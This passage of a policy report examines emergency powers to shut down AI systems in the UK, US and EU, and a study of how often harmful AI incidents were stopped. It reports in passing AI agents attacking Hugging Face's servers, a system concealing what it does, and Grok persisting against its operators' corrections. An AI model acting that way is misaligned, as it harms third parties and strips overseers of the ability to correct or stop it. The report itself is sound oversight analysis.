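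- an AI system caused it or contributed to it
- it poses a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life

Reasonable grounds are easier to establish than a completed incident, and the catastrophe need not have happened yet, but the harm must be on a large scale. A fault that affected emergency dispatch across the country would qualify, but a faulty agent at one ambulance service probably would not.

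The regulations would also have to require data centre operators and AI providers to have the equipment to carry out a direction and a secure channel for receiving one, and to hold regular drills. Sobel's version put these duties only on data centres. Clement-Jones extended them to AI providers, which matters because many systems used in Britain run on servers abroad. Failing to meet the requirements could lead to up to two years in prison.

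A company would have to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another one before resuming operations. No other law or bill in the table sets such conditions. The amendment does not specify who would decide whether the measures were good enough.

The Secretary of State must report to Parliament within seven days of a shutdown direction and try to arrange a debate. But the review provisions have a flaw, because a company that promptly obeyed the direction would have no express right under the clause to apply to the High Court. That right belongs to separate enforcement powers, which let officials close premises or turn systems off themselves when they suspect an offence. (The Lords version refers to the wrong subsection here, apparently because of a numbering mistake.) The company might have to rely on ordinary judicial review, without a clear route to the compensation that the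 clause allows the court to order.

The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". A week earlier, however, Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, had reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national-security risks.

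In October the government tabled its own clause. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their models, and impose sanctions on companies that refuse. Smith does not describe a power to shut a system down. As of December, there is no sign that the Lords have adopted Clement-Jones's amendment.

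### The argument for a shutdown power

In *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, Lieu argues that the federal government needs "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". The case for giving it that authority depends on five premises:

1. Ordinary procedure takes too long.
2. The company may be unable or unwilling to stop the system.
3. Officials can learn enough in time.
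4. The company can carry out the order, and doing so will reduce the harm.
5. A wrongful stop costs less than a missed one.

#### Is ordinary procedure too slow?

The EU's ordinary procedure can take more than five weeks. Opponents of AI-specific shutdown powers can reply that officials have moved much faster under existing laws. Italy's order took ChatGPT offline there in about a day, and the American order against Fable took that system offline in about the same time.

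Both cases depended on a law that happened to apply. Italy could act because ChatGPT processed personal data, and Commerce could act, if its legal theory was right, because some of Fable's users were foreign. Neither approach would work well against a fault that endangered only Americans and had little to do with their data. The premise therefore seems right for general-purpose models in the United States and Britain. It is weaker in the EU, where a national authority can act within days on a serious risk and the AI Office can have some systems disabled.

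A dedicated power might not be fast, either. The American bill requires the Secretary to consult two other senior officials and sets no deadline for a decision. The British amendment would have no effect until ministers wrote the regulations.

#### Would the company fail to stop the system itself?

Companies have usually stopped a system once they understood that it was causing harm, as OpenAI did in July.

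But a company can also dispute the danger. Officials say Anthropic withdrew Fable only when they ordered it to. A company whose main product is at stake is a poor judge of whether a warning is exaggerated.

A shutdown order can compel an unwilling company to act, but the company can comply only if it has the technical means to stop the system. To ensure that it does, a law has to require companies to build those means in advance, as SB 1047 would have done. This duty is probably the more valuable half of the American bill, because a company could use the shutdown mechanism in any emergency, including one that officials never hear about.

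#### Can officials know enough in time?

The hardest premise to defend is that officials will know in time which system to stop. In the Hugging Face incident, nobody knew at first whose agents to stop. The American bill would give a company 15 days to report a covered incident, and the harm may be over by then. One of the bill's triggers is a system concealing what it is doing, which officials can't act on until somebody discovers it.

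Officials may also depend on an interested party, as they did when Amazon warned them about Fable.

The best reply is to give officials better information before an emergency. Perez proposes an emergency power over AI infrastructure, along with enforceable access to evidence for supervising authorities and independent evaluators. The American bill would allow subpoenas and investigations, but these are slow if the department has never examined the model. Britain's October clause is stronger here, because officials who had already tested a model would understand a warning about it sooner. But according to Smith, they would still lack the power to stop the model.

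Access to evidence also has drawbacks. Smith objects that the clause gives the government very broad discretion and that Parliament had little time to examine it. She also cites research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She fears that further friction would deprive Britain of early access to models it needs for cyber defence. This concern is reasonable for routine inspections but weaker for a power that officials would use only in a catastrophe.

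#### Would the order reduce the harm?

The British government's main objection to an AI "kill switch" is that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the same model remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. A-Team Insight makes a similar point about companies' systems, where a domestic order may reach one part of a chain while the model or its backup is in another country.

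Models with published weights are the clearest example of systems that a developer may be unable to shut down, and none of these laws or bills gives a developer control over other people's copies. The American bill directs the Secretary to consider how companies release their weights when the Secretary updates the definitions, but it doesn't explain how a developer could shut down copies it does not control.

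The objection is strong if the danger is that a model exists, but much weaker if one particular system is doing the damage. If an AI agent running in a London data centre is disrupting British hospitals, shutting it down protects the hospitals even if someone in another country can download the same model. If the agent runs abroad, a British order might still make a local provider cut the agent's connection, although the attacker could look for another way in.

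Mark Boost runs the British cloud company Civo, which would benefit if more British organisations used domestic suppliers. In ITPro's *An AI kill switch only solves half the problem with national security*, he calls emergency powers a necessary safeguard that solves only half of the problem, and raises the question of sovereignty. The June order supports his point, since it also cut off users in Europe.

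Attackers could also target a shutdown mechanism. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records an MP's warning that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. He said that whoever controlled the switches might have been able to disable entire public transport networks. An attacker who could forge a shutdown order for an AI system might similarly disrupt every hospital that uses it.

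Under the usual approach, the government sends a shutdown order to people who check it before acting, rather than holding a remote switch itself. The secure channels and drills in the British amendment would help with these checks. But checking takes time, and every company would still have an internal mechanism that could turn off its whole service. Each company should require at least two people to use that mechanism and keep its own AI agents from reaching it.

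#### Does a wrongful stop cost less than a missed one?

Suppose officials think a danger is real with probability *p*. Let *M* be the harm from failing to stop the system if the danger is real, and *W* the harm from stopping it if the danger is not real. Stopping the system is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently, when *p* is greater than *W* / (*M* + *W*).

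If missing a real danger would do 19 times as much harm as an unnecessary shutdown, officials should act on a 5% chance of danger. If the two mistakes would be equally harmful, they should wait until the danger is more likely than not. Supporters of a shutdown power usually have the first kind of case in mind, such as a model attacking the electricity grid when shutting it down would mostly interrupt people writing emails.

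An unnecessary shutdown of an AI system can kill people if it takes emergency dispatch offline. Shutting down a whole data centre is riskier, because it may also hold hospital records and payment systems unrelated to the AI. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises similar concerns for businesses that depend on a model the bill covers.

The American bill does more than the British amendment to limit the disruption a shutdown could cause. It requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and it includes options that affect only one account or capability. The British amendment does not expressly require trying a narrower measure before closing a whole data centre.

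A shutdown also does more harm the longer it lasts. An ambulance service may manage by hand for one night but not for a week, so evidence too weak to justify the sixth day of a shutdown could still justify the first six hours. This is a strong reason for a time limit, but none of the five laws and bills has one.

The calculation also depends on officials estimating the danger honestly. The Secretary of Homeland Security is a political appointee, and the broad definition of loss of control would make it easy for the Secretary to find a covered incident at a company in a dispute with the administration. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when Commerce issued its June order, which shows why people would worry about this.

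Supporters can fairly reply that officials already use powers written for other purposes, with even fewer safeguards. Under the American bill, the Secretary would have to send Congress a report explaining the decision, and the company could go to federal court. But the bill sets no deadline for the report. The department that issued the order would also decide the company's first challenge, and could reject it by not answering. A judge may hesitate to question a claim about national security.

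A short time limit would help reduce both misuse and disruption. For example, an order could expire after 72 hours unless a judge extended it. The Secretary could still stop a model on a Saturday night with incomplete evidence, but would need a judge, who is outside the administration, to agree to keep it off past Tuesday night.

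## How often harmful systems are stopped, and whether duties are enforced

The case for new shutdown powers rests on the assumption that harmful AI systems keep running because nobody has the authority to stop them. Perez tested this against the AI Incident Database and found that nobody stopped the system in about four out of five incidents. He also found that where there was no means of stopping it, what was lacking was usually legal authority. His count of stops is fairly robust, but his conclusion about the law depends heavily on how he classified deepfakes.

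### What the study counted

In May 2026 the database held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his coding rules and gave the other 1,400 to two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each model read the same news reports without seeing the other's answers, and answered three questions about every incident:

1. Was the AI system central to the harm?
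2. What stopped the system, if anything did?
3. Could anyone have stopped it, and if the means did not exist, was the missing piece technical or legal?

Where the models disagreed, Perez decided the hardest cases himself and settled the rest with rules he had registered in advance. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these (80%). The other 241 break down as follows.

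| Who or what stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company or other private organisation, usually the system's own developer or operator | 76 | 32% |
| A regulator or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Regulators, governments and courts together made 99 stops, successfully intervening in about 8% of all the incidents. For example, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in São Paulo's metro, and an Italian court ruled that Deliveroo had to change the algorithm it used to rank its riders. Automatic cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop.

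Perez counts an incident as unstopped if the system kept running or if the harm ended on its own, so the 80% figure is not the share of live incidents that nobody stopped. In 2016, for example, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a lorry's trailer, killing the Tesla's driver, and the crash happened too quickly for any official to intervene. A separate figure for live incidents would be more useful here, but the study does not give one.

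The distinction between a stop and a later reaction also seems to be applied inconsistently. Under the coding rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete is not a stop, so the rules exclude the case of a Californian shopping mall that took its security robots out of service days after one hit a small child. Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after the death of Elaine Herzberg counts as a stop.

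### Could anyone have stopped the other 972?

Perez found that all 972 incidents could, in principle, have been stopped. In 340, a way to stop the system was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, somebody would first have had to create the legal authority (506 incidents) or build the technology (126).

The table divides the same 632 incidents in two ways, by type of harm and by type of system.

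| Group | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agentic | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The problem was usually technical in cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, so the overall 80% figure is a poor guide to the ambulance agent, which works with little supervision and can injure people.

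The agentic group isn't a good guide to it either, because the group is small and consists mostly of physical machines. Of its 30 technical gaps, 15 involve vehicles, eight robots and only six software agents. A car that can't recognise a hazard needs better sensors or software, whereas an ambulance service can disconnect a program. The physical-harm group is also more mixed than its name suggests, because 18 of its 51 technical gaps involve chatbots, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

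32% of agentic systems were stopped, compared with 18% of non-agentic ones. Perez suggests that institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or that these machines may be more dangerous, but says the evidence cannot show which. Permits may also explain part of the difference, since many of the agentic systems are cars that a regulator can take off the road.

Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 Grok kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. But the data end before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the count may understate how common such behaviour has become.

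### Is the law really what is missing?

The study uses "legal authority" to cover several different things. For example, an operator that could switch off its own system, but isn't legally required to, has the power and the capacity to stop it but no duty to do so. Perez accepts that a coder could reasonably call such a stop either available or absent. In 273 of the 972 unstopped incidents, one of the two models chose "available" and the other chose "absent".

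In one of Perez's main examples, a court already had the authority to intervene. COMPAS is software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court heard a challenge to it in 2016 and let judges keep using it, with some cautions. Perez classifies this as a legal gap because nobody had built a process for reviewing or withdrawing the software. That classification is fair, but a new power to suspend the software would have made no difference if whoever held it had agreed with the court.

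People also often leave existing powers unused. Perez counted 580 incidents in which a stop was available, and somebody used it in 238 (41%). If lawmakers had filled all 506 legal gaps and people had used the new powers at the same rate, the share of incidents stopped would have risen from 20% to about 37%. This rough estimate may be too low, because Perez's rules put many unclear cases in the "available but not used" group. Still, it suggests that creating powers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

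The classification of deepfakes matters even more. Perez told both models to treat harm from AI-made content that spreads on platforms as a legal gap, because he thinks the main things missing are a duty to take the content down and a remedy that works across borders. But his instructions also acknowledge that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher might call many of these gaps technical.

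Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal gaps, Codex cited it in 322, and both did in 249. Perez recoded as technical the 78 cases that the rule settled after the models had disagreed, which lowers the legal share from 80% to 68%. That check leaves out the many cases in which the models agreed because both were following the rule. The legal share is 67% if the 249 cases in which both cited the rule are removed, and 41% if they are counted as technical.

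The finding holds if the deepfakes are set aside but fails if they count as a technical problem. Treating them as a legal problem seems more sensible, because platforms can obey the removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act without being able to screen every upload. But this is a judgement about deepfakes, and we can infer little from it about a faulty agent or a model that someone is using to break into computers.

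### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Those scores are low, although kappa tends to understate agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Perez recorded the split between legal and technical gaps only after resolving the disagreements, so that split has no agreement figure.

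The models could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which both had agreed and changed the coding in five. He deliberately chose harder and more serious cases, so the error rate across the whole set is probably lower than one in five.

The share of incidents in which the system was not stopped is the result least affected by these problems. It is 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and about 86% if the disputed cases are coded the other way.

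Careful coding cannot correct for incidents the database leaves out. If an engineer disables a system before it hurts anyone, journalists seldom hear about it, so the true rate of stops is probably higher than 20%. The database also over-represents recent and highly visible harms, and at least half of its incidents date from 2024 or later.

### What news reports say about responses

Popchanovska and colleagues used more data and looked more broadly at what anyone did after an incident. They took 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, a similar repository called AIAAIC, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, using one news article for each entry. With a language model, GPT-5-mini, they identified a response in 6,902 of the articles, and they classified 6,893 of those.

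Restrictions on the system or its use appeared in 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries, depending on the collection. Action by a court, the police or a regulator appeared in 33.5% to 44.6%. Only 3.3% to 4.4% included a company denying responsibility or avoiding the issue, but this may be an undercount because the news rarely covers a company's silence.

The figure for restrictions is close to Perez's 20% partly by coincidence. It leaves out the 2,803 entries in which the model found no response, and including them would lower the share to between about 14% and 18%. It also counts changes milder than a stop, such as OpenAI adding break reminders to ChatGPT. But it misses some restrictions, because a single article, often the first one, won't mention a court order issued a year later. The two studies also share a source, so neither independently confirms the other.

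The gap between legal action and restrictions is more informative. Many of the legal actions were lawsuits and investigations that left the system running. Popchanovska and colleagues warn that the news covers lawsuits and fines more than quiet repairs, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, the gap fits the incidents described earlier, in which authorities more often pursued a company afterwards than stopped a system in time.

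### What makes a duty enforceable

A company that ignores its duty to stop a system may face no consequences for a long time. Such a duty is enforceable only to the extent that an authority can:

1. find out that the system is causing harm
2. get the evidence, even from an unwilling company
3. put enough qualified people on the case
4. act while the harm is still going on
5. impose a penalty that the company would rather avoid
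6. check that the system has really stopped

#### Finding out and getting the evidence

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from "a company blog post", according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Commission has since opened a complaints tool for the public and a confidential channel for whistleblowers, in addition to the one for firms that build on other companies' models.

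Perez would also have the ambulance service report serious incidents to the authority and the agent firm at the same time, instead of telling the firm first, so that the authority does not depend on the firm's version of events. This would place almost no burden on the service.

Sometimes the authority has known about a problem for years, so better detection would not have solved it. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-made impersonations of public figures. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that Meta's first four annual risk reports had identified the risk, which remained largely unchanged.

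Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. The AI Office used the same power to request information when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. The first requests came quickly for a new regulator, but six weeks after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

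In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, is using older powers to get similar information. CBS News reported in October that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. The FTC doesn't need an AI law for this, but to win a case it would have to show that a company had deceived consumers or treated them unfairly. That would be easier to show for a misleading safety claim than for an attack on another company's servers.

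Outside experts could gather evidence before anything goes wrong. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Perez points out that contracts rather than law would govern the arrangement. Evaluators whose access depends on a contract may find it harder to publish findings the company dislikes.

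#### Staff

The AI Office unit that evaluates models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The whole Office is larger, but this unit would have to judge whether a model is dangerous, and it covers every major developer. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.6 in July and Astra in September.

National authorities were further behind. 高 cites a European Parliament briefing that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, though the deadline was 2 August 2025. Naming a contact is about the easiest step in setting up a regulator, and it comes well before hiring staff who could examine an ambulance agent. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, the other states have until December 2027 to catch up.

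#### Speed

The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. Pingen lists three breaches: blue checkmarks that suggested X had verified users who had only paid, a poor public archive of advertisements, and obstacles for researchers who wanted public data. X then had to propose remedies. Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that the Commission accepted them on 15 July 2026. This was about two years and seven months after the case opened.

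The Meta case has taken just as long and has only reached preliminary findings. The European Commission opened it in April 2024, the same month as its much shorter TikTok Lite case, but Meta has far more to lose than TikTok did because it earns its money from advertising. Meanwhile, the Commission says, millions of scam advertisements appeared billions of times in the EU.

These cases show how long it takes to establish a breach, and an authority facing a live incident would use a faster procedure if it had one. Because the AI Act sets no deadline for the authority's evaluation, Perez proposes that when a deployer submits credible evidence, the authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period. Under that rule, the ambulance service could at least obtain a decision by submitting such evidence.

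#### Sanctions

EU fines on platforms have grown. In July 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, the largest DSA penalty until then (Stan (2026), in *AliExpress fine*). The maximum DSA fine is 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, twice the maximum percentage for model developers under the AI Act.

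California's SB 53 is much milder. Only the attorney general can ask a court for a civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for a single violation is less than 0.2% of a developer's annual revenue. Outsiders would also struggle to spot a missing report because, as Perez notes, incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law and California publishes only an anonymised annual summary.

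During a live incident, the form of a penalty matters as well as its size. Once a harmful system has run for a week, a fixed fine for that week gives the company no further reason to switch it off, whereas a penalty that grows every day does. The Commission can impose such periodic payments under the DSA, and Pingen reports that the Commission warned X it could face them if it did not fix its breaches.

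#### Checking that a system has stopped

Everalbum, a photo-storage app company, used its customers' pictures to train face-recognition software without proper consent. In 2021 the FTC ordered it to delete the face data it had extracted without permission, along with any models or algorithms it had developed with that data, because otherwise the company would have kept software built from that data. Everalbum had 90 days to comply and then had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement.

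That statement was the main proof. Perez explains that stronger proof is hard to get because someone can copy a model's weights quickly, and further training can make a copy difficult to recognise. An inspector can establish that a file is gone from one server, but not that nobody has another copy. The threat of a perjury charge discourages executives from lying, but it doesn't help with a copy they have forgotten.

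The FTC's 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required deletion and banned the chain from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. A ban is probably easier to police than deletion, because shop staff and suppliers would be likely to notice a breach.

A hosted system's shutdown is easier to confirm. Anyone who tried to use Fable in June could see that it was offline, but this check covers only public access. In July, OpenAI's own staff needed ten days to find the last running version of a model that no outsider could reach. In the ambulance example, the ambulance service could confirm that the agent had stopped changing its queue, but only the agent firm or the host could confirm that the program was off.

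A company may also obey an order in a way that defeats the order's purpose. A US court required Apple to let app developers link to purchases outside its App Store. Apple allowed the links, then charged a commission on those sales and showed users a warning screen that the judge found was meant to deter them. She held Apple in contempt in 2025. An appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case. Epic Games, which brought the lawsuit, had a strong commercial reason to monitor Apple's compliance. Emergency callers don't know which software ranks them, so a regulator would have to monitor compliance for them.

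The Commission's settlement with the marketplace Temu relies largely on the company to check whether its own changes work. After a €200 million fine, Temu agreed to measure with "reliable metrics" whether the changes reduce the risk of illegal content, and it has four months to produce an interim assessment (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)). That may be adequate for a marketplace, but a developer told to shut down a dangerous model should have to prove within hours that it has done so, to someone who can inspect its servers.

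### How regulators answer the criticism

Critics such as Vergnolle accuse the Commission of enforcing the DSA too weakly, as in the Grok case. In public, the Commission has spent more effort answering the opposite complaint, that it enforces the law too harshly. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul its fine, and in September the US Justice Department applied to support the company. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that the EU was enforcing its law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case" (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

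Regnier was defending the first DSA fine against people who thought it should not exist, but his answer also contains the best excuse for the Commission's slowness. The Commission has to defend each decision in court, and in this case the company has the US government's support. If judges annulled the fine because officials had rushed it, every later case would be harder.

The Commission can also cite larger fines and the AI Office's early requests for information. Ofcom reasonably argues in its defence that the law sets a high bar for blocking a service.

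A final decision takes two years because the Commission needs a solid case. That is a much weaker reason for its reluctance to use interim measures, which require much less proof and which it can lift if it finds nothing wrong.
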